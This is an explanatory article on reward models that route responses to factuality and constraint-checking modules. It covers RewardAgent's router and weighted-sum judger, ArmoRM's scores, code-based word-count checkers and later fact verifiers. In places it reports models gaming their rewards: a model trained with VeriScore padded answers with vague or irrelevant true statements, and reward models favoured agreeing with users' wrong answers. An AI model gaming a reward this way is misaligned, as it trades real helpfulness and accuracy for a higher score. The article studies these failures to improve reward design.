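# Reward models that route responses to specialized verification modules

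## Preference scores, verifiable checks and the idea of routing between them

A reward model scores a language model's response to an instruction, or picks the better of two responses, as a stand-in for human judgment. Human judgment is slow and expensive, and training a language model takes a great deal of it, so developers collect a limited set of human choices and train a reward model to predict them. Since 2023 researchers have also built reward systems that supplement this score with separate checks, such as a web search that tests a factual claim or code that counts words. A router determines which checks apply to a given case.

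### What the score is for and where it comes from

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n responses to the same instruction, the reward model scores each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring response. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the scores to adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of responses instead of numeric scores. The reward model labels which response in each pair is preferred, and training raises the likelihood of that response relative to the rejected one. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) describes an online version in which, at each step, the language model writes new candidates, a reward model sorts them into pairs, and the language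 model trains on those pairs. In all of these uses, the reward model's mistakes affect the result. For example, best-of-n selects the response the reward model scores highest, so if the reward model overrates some kind of response, a large enough n will produce one and the system will keep it.

Most reward models learn from paired comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to one instruction and marks the better one. The standard way to turn such marks into scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength and that a judge picks an item with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. If the strength is the exponential of an unbounded score r, the usual form in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the probability becomes

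$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where x is the instruction, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any difference in scores to a probability between 0 and 1. Training makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimizes a loss, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write as

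$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\big)$$

Suppose the model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss is about 0.31 if the annotator picks A and about 1.31 if the annotator picks B, in which case training raises B's score and lowers A's. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results because the formula uses only the difference. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing on its own, which is a problem when a developer wants to add it to the result of a word count.

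The formula also has no term for truth. The reward model can lower its loss by using any feature of a response that helps predict the annotators' choices, whether accuracy or the number of bullet points.

### Where a preference score goes wrong

Longer responses are chosen more often in preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies, from the first uses of human feedback on language models to this year, in which scores correlate with length independently of quality. Length is the best-known case, but *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers several other features that a script can count, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text.

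The benchmark RM-Bench separates style from substance by presenting each correct and incorrect response in three styles: plain, longer, and longer with Markdown formatting. In the hard split, the incorrect response always has the more elaborate style, and in the easy split, the correct one does. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on either split. A reward model that relies on content should do well on both, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, while one that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy split and badly on the hard one.

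*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models on the hard split and found an average accuracy of 52.5%, with individual models between 44.6% and 60.0%. It also tested them on a set of human votes in which style conflicts with the voters' preference. Accuracy on this set ranged from 20.3% to 50.7%, and four of the five models scored below chance. The models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and four date from 2024. The newest, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, had the best result on the hard split but reached only 22.9% on the votes.

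Developers have known about length bias for years and now train against it, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Padding leaves the answer unchanged, so a sound model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often in either form. An older model built on DeBERTa picked the correct solution at chance when it was unpadded and at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the reward for length, had the opposite bias, scoring short incorrect solutions above long correct ones.

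Fein and colleagues also found faults unrelated to length. When a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer to a question that the models otherwise got right, they favoured agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

Some of this can be fixed. Liu and colleagues edit the final layer of the reward model to reduce its dependence on features such as length, which raised the hard-split average to 60.8%. Fein and colleagues remove the direction that corresponds to length or to hedging from the model's internal activations. This reduced both biases with little loss of accuracy elsewhere, but it failed on agreement with the user, where it reduced helpful agreement along with harmful agreement. These repairs only remove misleading cues, so the reward model still has to assess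 a date or a dosage from whatever its weights store.

RewardBench 2 gives an idea of how well that works. Most of its items have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. In the factuality part, the wrong responses contain factual errors, some of them planted and subtle. In the precise instructions part, each prompt carries a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", and only one response obeys it. The best model in Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 84.6% on factuality and 66.3% on precise instructions, where only six of the 21 leading models in their table got above 50%. Malik and colleagues determined which responses obeyed these constraints with short verifier functions, so a little code could answer this narrow question more reliably than the best reward model.

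LLM judges, language models that evaluate responses in text, have the same weakness, although good instructions help them considerably. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 69.1% on factuality and 45.0% on precise instructions. With a reusable evaluation guide in its prompt, the same model reached 84.4% and 76.1%. The gain on precise instructions was measured on few cases, because the benchmark has only 160 such prompts and the method uses 100 of them to produce the guide.

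Human annotators also make mistakes. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in one of two long responses and asked three non-expert annotators which was better. Excluding ties, the annotators picked the response without the planted errors 76.8% of the time. A reward model that perfectly predicted such annotators' choices would still be wrong on nearly a quarter of those pairs.

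### Checks that bring in evidence

A judge that works only from the text it is given lacks outside evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples the result of running a program, the current state of a web page, and the latest prescribing information for a drug. Verifiable checks supply such evidence, and the common ones differ in what they need before they can run.

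| Check | How it works | What it can settle | Where it is no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Compares the final answer with a stored reference | Arithmetic, short factual questions | Essays, or any question without a stored answer |
| Unit tests | Run the submitted program on test inputs | Whether code does its job | Prose, or code without tests |
| Constraint code | Counts words, looks for a keyword, parses a format | Hard constraints, meaning requirements that code can test | Soft constraints, such as a friendly tone |
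| Retrieved evidence | Searches for text that bears on a claim and compares the two | Factual claims | Fiction, opinion, facts that the search does not cover |

The last row is less firm than the others because the check itself relies on a language model's judgment, as Findeis and colleagues acknowledge of their fact-checking tool. In that tool, a language model splits a response into single claims, rewrites each so that it stands alone, and reads web search results to decide whether they support it. On their pairs with planted errors, the tool raised a plain GPT-4o judge's agreement with the ground truth from 63% to 81%. A GPT-4o judge with a much more elaborate prompt improved only from 78% to 80%, so better instructions alone may achieve part of the plain judge's gain.

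No single check covers everything people ask of a language model, and even similar tasks can need different checks. Findeis and colleagues built a separate mathematics checker after their general code tool transferred poorly to mathematical responses in early tests. Running every check on every response is a poor solution, because searches cost money and take time, and a check with nothing to test can still return a score. Checks also cannot simply replace the preference score. If two programs pass all their tests but one is far easier to read, a reward based only on checks would score them equally.

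An earlier design put the checks inside the reward model. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, a reward model that can call tools before it scores an answer to a question. Themis first writes a thought about whether a tool would help, then writes the tool call with its arguments. After the tool returns its output, Themis writes a rationale, and a last layer turns the whole record into a number. Its seven tools include a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator and Google search. Themis is trained with a pairwise loss plus a language-modelling loss on worked examples of tool use, which Li and colleagues produced largely with GPT-4.

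With all the tools in one model, Themis ranked 93.3% of test pairs correctly, against 75.6% for a reward model on the same base without tools. Much of the gap comes from translation, where accuracy rose from 33.7% to 90.9%. On questions that call for Google search, accuracy fell to 64.9%, below both the model without tools (72.4%) and a version of Themis trained on search alone (76.1%). Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the search questions, many of them from Reddit, and the domains of the other tools. The test pairs also came from the same collection as the training data. On 150 pairs from a general preference dataset, without further training, Themis was 55.0% accurate, slightly above chance.

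### Router, module, judger

In most later systems, a separate router, rather than the scoring model, selects which verification modules to run in each case. Each module checks one property of a response, such as factual accuracy or a length limit. In some systems, the router selects among whole reward models instead. A judger combines the module results and the preference score into one reward. The terms router and judger come from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), whose system, RewardAgent, uses a prompted language model as the router and a weighted sum as the judger.

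Systems differ in what the router receives as input. RewardAgent's router receives only the instruction. This saves compute, since one decision covers every response to the same instruction, and it should be enough for hard constraints, because the instruction states them, as with a limit of 100 words. Factual claims are harder to predict from the instruction. A request for advice on moving to Lisbon may produce a response full of claims about visa rules and rents, or one that contains nothing to look up.

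Findeis and colleagues have a language model answer questions about each response, such as whether running code would help to assess it, and use an ordinary LLM judge if no tool fits. The two responses in a pair can therefore call for different treatment, a problem that a router that reads only the instruction avoids. When a tool seems useful for only one response, their system uses the ordinary judge half the time, at random. Wu and Lu argue that a reward model's reliability depends on the responses and the contrast between them, so their router reads the instruction and both responses before selecting a reward model.

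Yue and colleagues offer some indirect evidence of how much accuracy a router might lose by seeing only the instruction. When they had the language model Qwen3-8B write marking criteria from the query alone and then judge responses by those criteria, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. In a sample of the failures, 34.2% involved missing criteria, which they attribute mainly to the model writing the criteria before it saw the responses. Choosing among a few modules is easier than writing criteria, so a router would probably lose less accuracy.

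A router can make three kinds of error. In a missed check, it does not call a module that the case requires, so the reward relies on the preference score instead. In a needless check, it calls a module that does not apply, such as a fact search on a limerick, and the result still enters the reward. In a wrong check, it calls one module in place of another, such as a fact search when the instruction sets a word limit.

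## RewardAgent: a prompted router and a weighted sum

RewardAgent adds two checks to a preference score, one for factual accuracy and one for hard constraints such as word limits. Peng and colleagues at Tsinghua University released their paper in February 2025 and published it that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The paper proposes a general scheme called agentic reward modeling. RewardAgent is one implementation of it, and its few parts make it easier to see what each contributes to the reward.

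### The equation

The scheme fits in one line:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \cdot r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \cdot a_i(x,y)$$

Here x is the instruction, y is a response to it, and r(x,y) is the final reward. r_RM(x,y) is the preference score from an ordinary reward model, and λ is the weight on that score. aᵢ(x,y) is the score that verification module i gives the response, and wᵢ is the weight on that module. A_x is the set of modules that the router selects for instruction x. There are two modules, a constraint check and a factuality check, and the router can select both, either one, or neither. If it selects neither, the sum is zero and RewardAgent behaves like the ordinary reward model.

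Because A_x depends on the instruction alone, no response can beat a rival merely by having an extra term in its sum.

Rewards for different instructions can be on different scales. If each check can add at most 1 point, a response to an instruction that triggers both checks can earn a reward near 3, while a response to one that triggers neither cannot get much above 1. Best-of-n and DPO are unaffected because they only compare responses to the same instruction. An algorithm such as PPO, which uses the reward's numerical value, would have to account for the difference.

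The factuality module looks for points where two responses contradict each other, so a response's factuality score can change with the response it is paired with. The equation also omits this dependence, since it shows the score as a function of one instruction and one response.

### The router and its prompt

The router is a prompted language model with no training for the task. Peng and colleagues built one version of RewardAgent on GPT-4o mini and another on Llama3-8B Instruct, both small models from 2024. In each version, the same model does the routing and runs the factuality module.

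The prompt gives the router the instruction and a list of the two checks, each with a name, an identifier and one sentence about when it applies. The router replies with A if the instruction needs the constraint check, B if it needs the factuality check, and both identifiers if it needs both. The prompt tells the router to omit the identifier of any check the instruction does not need, so a reply with no identifier means no checks.

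The constraint check applies when the instruction places any additional requirement on the output. The router's prompt gives length, keywords, format, number of sections, frequency and order as examples. The factuality check applies when the response "potentially contains claims about factual information or world knowledge".

That second condition is very broad. It concerns the response, which the router never sees, and the word "potentially" makes a mere possibility sufficient. Taken literally, it would trigger the factuality check for almost everything, including some fiction, since a short story can contain dates. A language model will probably apply some common sense, but the prompt does not specify how much, and the two models that Peng and colleagues used may well interpret the condition differently.

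The constraint condition is loose in a different way. Its phrase "any additional requirement" covers soft constraints such as a friendly tone or a reading level, but the module it triggers tests only hard constraints. The router has to infer from the examples, which are all things code can test, that an instruction with only soft constraints should not trigger the module.

The router outputs only yes or no for each check, with no degree of importance or confidence, and the judger gives every selected check full weight. The router's prompt contains no sample instructions with correct answers and no information about what a check costs.

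A developer can add a third check to such a simple router by writing one more sentence, without collecting data or retraining anything. Peng and colleagues count this flexibility among the benefits of their scheme. But the router does not learn from its mistakes, so the developer has to rewrite the prompt or switch to a better language model to correct a recurring error.

RewardAgent has only two checks and could run both every time, but Peng and colleagues give two reasons for routing. First, it saves computation, since the router needs one short call per instruction while the factuality module alone takes four steps. This saving is limited because the factuality condition is so broad that the router will seldom skip that check. Second, each module is a chain of language-model steps, any of which can go wrong, so errors may accumulate. Both reasons become stronger as the number of modules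 grows.

### ArmoRM, the source of the preference score

For the preference score, Peng and colleagues use ArmoRM, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. Wang, Xiong and colleagues designed it to make scores easier to interpret (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). An ordinary reward model trained on paired choices gives one number with no indication of what it rewarded, whereas ArmoRM predicts 19 separate ratings and combines them into a score.

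The ratings come from eight datasets in which people or language models graded responses on named qualities, such as helpfulness, truthfulness or code readability. Grades show how much better one response is than another, which a choice between the two does not. For example, a pair graded 1 and 5 produces the same choice as a pair graded 2 and 3. The datasets use different scales, such as 0 to 4 or 1 to 10, so Wang and colleagues converted all the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. They then froze an existing Llama-3 reward model and fitted a linear layer on top to predict the 19 ratings.

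A second component, the gating network, takes the model's internal representation of the instruction and outputs a weight for each of the 19 ratings. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The safety rating should get a large weight when an instruction is likely to draw an unsafe answer, and helpfulness should count for more when the instruction is a mathematics question.

Wang and colleagues found that most of the ratings were highly correlated with verbosity, so a weighted average of them would favour long responses. To counter this, they subtract a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each rating. They choose each multiple so that the corrected rating no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset. The score is

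$$r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(r_k(x,y) - p_k \cdot r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

where gₖ(x) is the gating weight on rating k, rₖ(x,y) is the predicted rating, r_verbose(x,y) is the predicted verbosity rating, and pₖ is the size of the penalty.

ArmoRM did well for its size. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, it scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its frozen base and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

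RewardAgent's preference score thus already uses a set of weights that changes with the instruction. Some of ArmoRM's 19 ratings, including truthfulness and instruction-following, overlap with the checks, but ArmoRM predicts them without searching for evidence or running code.

### What a weight of 1.0 does

The judger computes the equation with λ and every wᵢ set to 1.0. Equal weights give the terms equal influence only if the terms vary by similar amounts. When a system chooses between two responses, only the difference between their rewards matters, so a term affects the choice to the extent that it differs between them.

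ArmoRM's score varies very little. Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe it as a score between 0 and 1 on the model's download page, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*. This range follows roughly from averaging ratings that run from 0 to 1, but the architecture does not enforce it, and the verbosity penalty can push a score below 0.

Within that range, good and bad responses get similar scores. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared ArmoRM's scores for the better and worse response in about 700 RewardBench pairs. The average gap was 0.08 on pairs testing helpfulness, 0.10 on safety, 0.05 on verbosity and 0.02 on correctness. These figures are approximate because Nadaf's tool averages the 19 ratings equally instead of applying the gating weights.

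The training of the gating network suggests the same order of magnitude. Wang and colleagues fitted it to pairs of preferred and rejected responses with the usual logistic formula, after multiplying the score by a trainable factor that started at 100. At that starting value, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to a 73% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 0.05 to a chance above 99%. RewardAgent's sum has no such factor, so a gap of 0.05 adds only 0.05 to the reward.

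The constraint module scores each hard constraint 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and returns the average. Breaking one constraint lowers the average by a full point if the instruction has only one, and by 0.2 if it has five, which is still twice the largest of Nadaf's average gaps.

The range of the factuality module is less clear. In the body of the paper, Peng and colleagues state that it gives each response an integer score from 0 to 1, meaning only 0 or 1. In the appendix, they prompt the language model for a score between 1 and 10. They describe no step that converts one scale into the other. The conversion would be simple, and their code may well include it, but the choice of scale has large effects.

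| Term in the sum | Range | Typical or possible difference between two responses |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM's preference score | Roughly 0 to 1 | About 0.02 to 0.10 on average |
| Constraint module | 0 to 1 | 1 for breaking a single constraint, 0.2 for breaking one of five |
| Factuality module, as the text describes it | 0 or 1 | 1 if the module finds only one response accurate |
| Factuality module, as the prompt asks for it | 1 to 10 | Up to 9 |

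On either reading, when a check separates two responses, its result nearly always outweighs ArmoRM's preference score, which decides only when the checks tie or cancel out. If the judger adds the 1 to 10 scores without conversion, the factuality module also dominates the constraint module, because a difference of one step on the factuality scale equals the most that the constraint module can contribute.

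This policy is defensible when the checks are right. A user who sets a word limit usually means it, and few readers would accept a false claim in exchange for better prose. But the reward is sensitive to a module's mistakes, because the preference score is too weak to correct them. Under a 100-word limit, a 101-word response also loses the same full point as a 300-word response.

### An example with invented scores

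The scores in this example are invented. A user asks for a biography of Qomolangma, the Tibetan name for Mount Everest, within 100 words. One response has 150 words of polished prose with headings, and it dates the first confirmed ascent to 1951. The other has 80 plain words and gives the correct year, 1953. The opening illustration in Peng and colleagues' paper is similar. In it, a conventional reward model prefers a response for its style and length, overlooking its factual errors and its failure to follow the instruction.

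The instruction sets a word limit, and any biography of a mountain consists of factual claims, so the router should call both checks. Suppose that ArmoRM gives the longer response 0.60 and the shorter one 0.52. The constraint module gives them 0 and 1. If the factuality module also returns 0 and 1, the rewards are

$$r(\text{longer}) = 1.0 \times 0.60 + 1.0 \times 0 + 1.0 \times 0 = 0.60$$

$$r(\text{shorter}) = 1.0 \times 0.52 + 1.0 \times 1 + 1.0 \times 1 = 2.52$$

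ArmoRM alone would have scored the longer response 0.08 higher. The two checks favour the shorter response by 2 points, so it wins by 1.92 overall. The longer response would win only if λ exceeded 25.

In this case the scale of the factuality score does not affect the choice, because both checks favour the same response. Suppose instead that the longer response is accurate and the shorter one gets a height wrong by a few metres. The longer response now passes the factuality check but fails the length check, and the shorter one does the opposite. The table below uses the same ArmoRM scores for both cases. For the error about the ascent, the language model scores the longer response 4 out of 10 and the shorter one 9. For the error about the height, it scores the longer response 9 and the shorter one 7. If the factuality score can only be 0 or 1, a response with any error gets 0.

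| Factuality scale | Longer response has the wrong year: longer, shorter | Shorter response has the slip: longer, shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.60, **2.52** | **1.60**, 1.52 |
| 1 to 10, divided by 10 | 1.00, **2.42** | 1.50, **2.22** |
| 1 to 10, unchanged | 4.60, **10.52** | **9.60**, 8.52 |

Bold marks the winner. When the shorter response has the slip, the winner changes with the scale. If scores are 0 or 1, the two checks cancel and the longer response wins by ArmoRM's 0.08. If scores are divided by 10, the slip loses the shorter response only 0.2, and it wins because of the word limit. If scores are unconverted, the slip loses it 2 points, more than it gains from the word limit, and the longer response wins again.

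No scale is correct for every user, but a sum with fixed weights gives every user the same answer. Someone who needs a caption for a museum label may have room for exactly 100 words and would rather fix a wrong height than cut 50 words, while someone compiling a fact sheet would rather have the height right.

A developer who replaces ArmoRM with another base model has to rescale the new model's scores or choose a new λ. Peng and colleagues describe RewardAgent as independent of the reward model that supplies the preference score, and the rest of the system can indeed stay the same. The right weights, however, depend on the scale of that model's scores. Nadaf also measured Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an ordinary reward model with a single output, and found average gaps between 4.5 and 9.4, around a hundred times as large as ArmoRM's. The average gap on helpfulness pairs was 6.4. If the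 longer response about Qomolangma led by that much, two checks worth 1 point each could not overcome its lead, and RewardAgent would again choose the long response with the wrong year.

### Weights that depend on the instruction

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that other values of λ and wᵢ may suit other uses. They suggest that the judger could adjust the weights to each instruction, as ArmoRM's gating network does for its ratings, but leave this for future work. Such a judger would give more weight to the length check for the museum label and to the factuality check for the fact sheet. It could also give a doubtful check a small weight, whereas the router can only include or omit it.

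Suitable data for training the weights is hard to find. Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM's gating network on ten datasets with about a million pairs of preferred and rejected responses. If a developer trained the weights on checks in the same way, the weights would reflect annotators' choices, and annotators overlook errors, as they did in Findeis and colleagues' experiment. This would reduce the weight on the factuality check in exactly the cases where it correctly flags an error that annotators missed. A developer would probably need pairs in which someone has established the facts independently.

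Learned weights can also be hard to interpret. In an example on the page that accompanies ArmoRM, a user asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and code complexity gets the largest weight of the 19 ratings, about 0.20. Wang and colleagues trained the gating network to predict choices, so a rating can get a large weight even if its name has nothing to do with the question. RewardAgent's fixed weights are crude, but they make it easy to see why one response scored higher than another.

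Peng and colleagues implemented only the factuality and constraint modules. They chose these because they regard both areas as current weaknesses of reward models, and they encourage others to add more modules. They also want a better router, since choosing modules by hand improved their results. For narrow, well-defined tasks, they suggest using only the matching module, which means setting λ to 0 and fixing A_x in advance. For example, a developer who only needs to enforce word limits can skip the router and the preference score.

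## The checks RewardAgent calls: factuality search and constraint code

RewardAgent's checks usually outweigh its preference score, so the reward depends mainly on whether the two modules that perform them are correct. Both modules are short chains of language-model calls. One gathers evidence about factual claims, and the other writes and runs Python code to test hard constraints such as word limits.

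### Checking only where two responses disagree

The thorough way to assess the facts in a long response is to check all of them. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compare each fact with a knowledge source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

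Here 𝒜_y is the set of atomic facts in response y, C is the knowledge source, and the term in the sum is 1 if C supports the fact and 0 otherwise. A biography with 30 atomic facts, 27 of them supported, scores 0.9.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that this measure gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers a biography's score as much as a wrong cause of death. The measure also assumes that the knowledge source never contradicts itself and that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact. Min and colleagues add that the score ignores what a response leaves out, so a response can score higher by stating fewer facts.

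Checking every fact is also expensive. Min and colleagues estimated that having people check 6,500 texts would have cost $26,000, or $4 per text. They built an automated version, FActScore, with an error rate below 2%. FActScore still needs an average of 36 web searches per response, and SAFE, a later method of the same kind, needs 107, according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). At FActScore's rate, comparing two responses takes about 72 searches, and choosing the best of 32 takes more than 1,100.

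Peng and colleagues designed RewardAgent's factuality module to avoid most of these searches by looking up only the points on which two responses contradict each other. The module works in four steps, shown here with the two invented biographies of Qomolangma, one of which dates the first confirmed ascent to 1951 and the other to 1953.

1. **Find the difference.** The language model reads both responses, without the instruction, and lists the main contradictions between their claims. Here it should list the two dates. If it finds no contradiction, it returns an empty list.
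2. **Write a query.** The model reads the instruction and the contradiction and writes a search query to settle it, such as "year of first confirmed ascent of Mount Everest".
3. **Gather evidence.** The module either runs the query on Google or has the language model answer it from memory. RewardAgent uses memory by default.
4. **Score both responses.** The model reads the evidence and the two full responses and gives each a factuality score.

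One contradiction needs one query, so a pair of responses costs one search, or a few, instead of about 72.

This saving means the module doesn't look up errors that both responses share. If both biographies give the mountain's height as 8,611 metres, which is the height of K2, the module doesn't check it. This does little harm when the system only picks one of the two responses, because the error counts equally against both. It matters more when an algorithm such as PPO uses the score itself, since two wrong responses can both score well. Responses sampled from the same language model probably share many errors, because the model learned the same false information for both.

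The module can also overlook a false claim that only one response makes. Suppose the longer of two biographies describes an expedition that never took place and the shorter one does not mention it. The responses do not contradict each other, so the first step may well leave the claim out. The model that scores the responses reads them in full and might notice the false claim, but it has no evidence about the expedition. This weakness favours long responses, which tend to make more claims that the other response does not mention, and many preference scores already reward length too much.

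Using memory as evidence adds another risk, because language models without search often accept claims that the evidence does not support. Zheng and colleagues found that, on two benchmarks, Qwen3-8B accepted 89% and 90% of such claims, GPT-4.1 74% and 61%, and Claude Opus 4.8 69% and 42%. RewardAgent's model has an easier task, since it has to settle one specific contradiction instead of judging every claim in a long text. But if its memory wrongly dates the ascent to 1951, it will still produce evidence for the wrong response.

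### Writing a small program for each constraint

The constraint module works on one response at a time. The language model first lists the hard constraints in the instruction. The example instruction in the prompt asks for a summary of at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections, which gives three constraints. Peng and colleagues tell the model to list only explicitly stated constraints and to leave out the quality of the answer.

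For each constraint, the model then writes a Python function that takes the response as text and returns True or False. The module runs the function in a Python interpreter. If the code crashes or is invalid, the module sends the code and the error message back to the model to correct. The module returns the average of the results, counting True as 1 and False as 0. In the version of RewardAgent built on Llama3-8B Instruct, the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B writes and corrects the code.

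A checker for "at most 100 words" can be two lines long:

```python
def check_following(response):
    return len(response.split()) <= 100
```

The `split()` function cuts the text at spaces and line breaks, and `len` counts the pieces. This is close to a word count, but it can cause the check to reject a good response. For example, if a biography has 96 words in five bullet points that each start with a hyphen and a space, the code counts the hyphens as words, gets 101, and returns False.

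The same function can pass a bad response. Writers often join words with a slash or a long dash and no spaces, and `split()` counts the joined words as one, so a 104-word biography with five such pairs counts as 99 words. Chinese text usually has no spaces between words, so a biography of several hundred words may count as a handful. An empty response also passes.

The repair step catches none of these mistakes because this function runs without errors, and repair starts only when the interpreter reports one. A developer could catch some of them by running each new checker on a few texts with known answers, such as a bulleted list of exactly 100 words.

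A faulty checker does the most damage when its errors affect some responses more than others. If it returned True for everything, it would add the same point to every response and change no comparison. A checker that counts bullet-point hyphens as words consistently favours plain paragraphs over lists, and a language model trained on its scores could learn to avoid lists whenever an instruction sets a word limit.

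Simple checkers seem to be reliable on the whole. In *VerIF*, a later project on training with constraints, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write checkers for length, format and keywords. They inspected the code by hand and found almost no errors, but they give no count, and RewardAgent uses smaller models to write its code.

### Factuality modules since RewardAgent

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (October 2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues proposed a factuality reward that scores one response without splitting it into claims. The reward is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Before training, they ran a Google search for each prompt and saved up to ten web pages. During training, a keyword-based search picked the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages, and Qwen3-32B compared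 them with the whole response in one pass. This was two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately.

Chen and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. For comparison, they trained the same model with VeriScore as the reward, which is the share of a response's verifiable claims that the evidence supports. The hallucination rate in the table is the share of incorrect claims in long responses, or the share of incorrect answers to short questions. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model judges the quality of open-ended responses.

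| Reward used in training | Hallucination rate, long responses | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality rating from a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore (share of supported claims) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

VeriScore also reduced errors, but response quality dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues found that the model had learned to write vague, obviously true statements and to add correct but irrelevant facts, both of which raise the share of supported claims. Adding true statements to a false response does not raise the binary reward. After training with the binary reward, the model's biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

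The binary reward has its own loophole, because a response that makes no claims cannot contradict anything. Chen and colleagues use this to teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. But when they weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model gave very short, uninformative answers. The reward also does not penalize false claims that the retrieved passages do not cover.

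When Chen and colleagues had the same verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10 instead of returning 0 or 1, the model in training learned to write in styles that the verifier overrated. RewardAgent could have a similar problem because its scoring prompt uses a scale from 1 to 10. RewardAgent rates a response after searching on a specific contradiction, which leaves less room for style to affect the score, but the rating still covers the whole response.

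EAVer, which Zheng and colleagues released in September 2026, returns to checking individual claims but reduces the number of searches. One trained model lists the claims in a response, rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and groups claims about the same person, place or event. If it has high confidence in every claim in a group, it judges them without a search. Otherwise it searches, writes a short summary of the evidence and uses it to judge every claim in the group. For the biography of Qomolangma, one search could settle the height, the location and the date of the first ascent.

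Zheng and colleagues trained EAVer on 1,447 worked examples that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels. EAVer does not receive these labels when it checks a new response. The table compares the version built on Qwen3-8B with earlier methods that use search. Macro-F1 averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so a verifier cannot score well by accepting everything. Cells with two values give the result on VeriFastScore, a benchmark similar to the training data, and then on FaStFact-Bench, which has human labels and was not used in training.

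| Method | Searches per response | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8, 64.6 | 56.6%, 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4, 62.1 | 64.0%, 65.6% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6, 65.0 | 38.3%, 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 73.4, 74.1 | 41.6%, 35.9% |

EAVer performs better overall than VeriFastScore, a trained verifier that shares its name with the benchmark, and uses a fifth as many searches. EAVer still accepts more than a third of unsupported claims, and in RewardAgent each such mistake could decide the outcome.

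EAVer also makes a routing decision when it chooses whether to search, and the model's confidence is an imperfect guide to that choice. The final labels were correct for 85.1% of high-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence ones, but only 67.3% of medium-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims sound familiar and lead to broad queries. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

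### Constraint modules since RewardAgent

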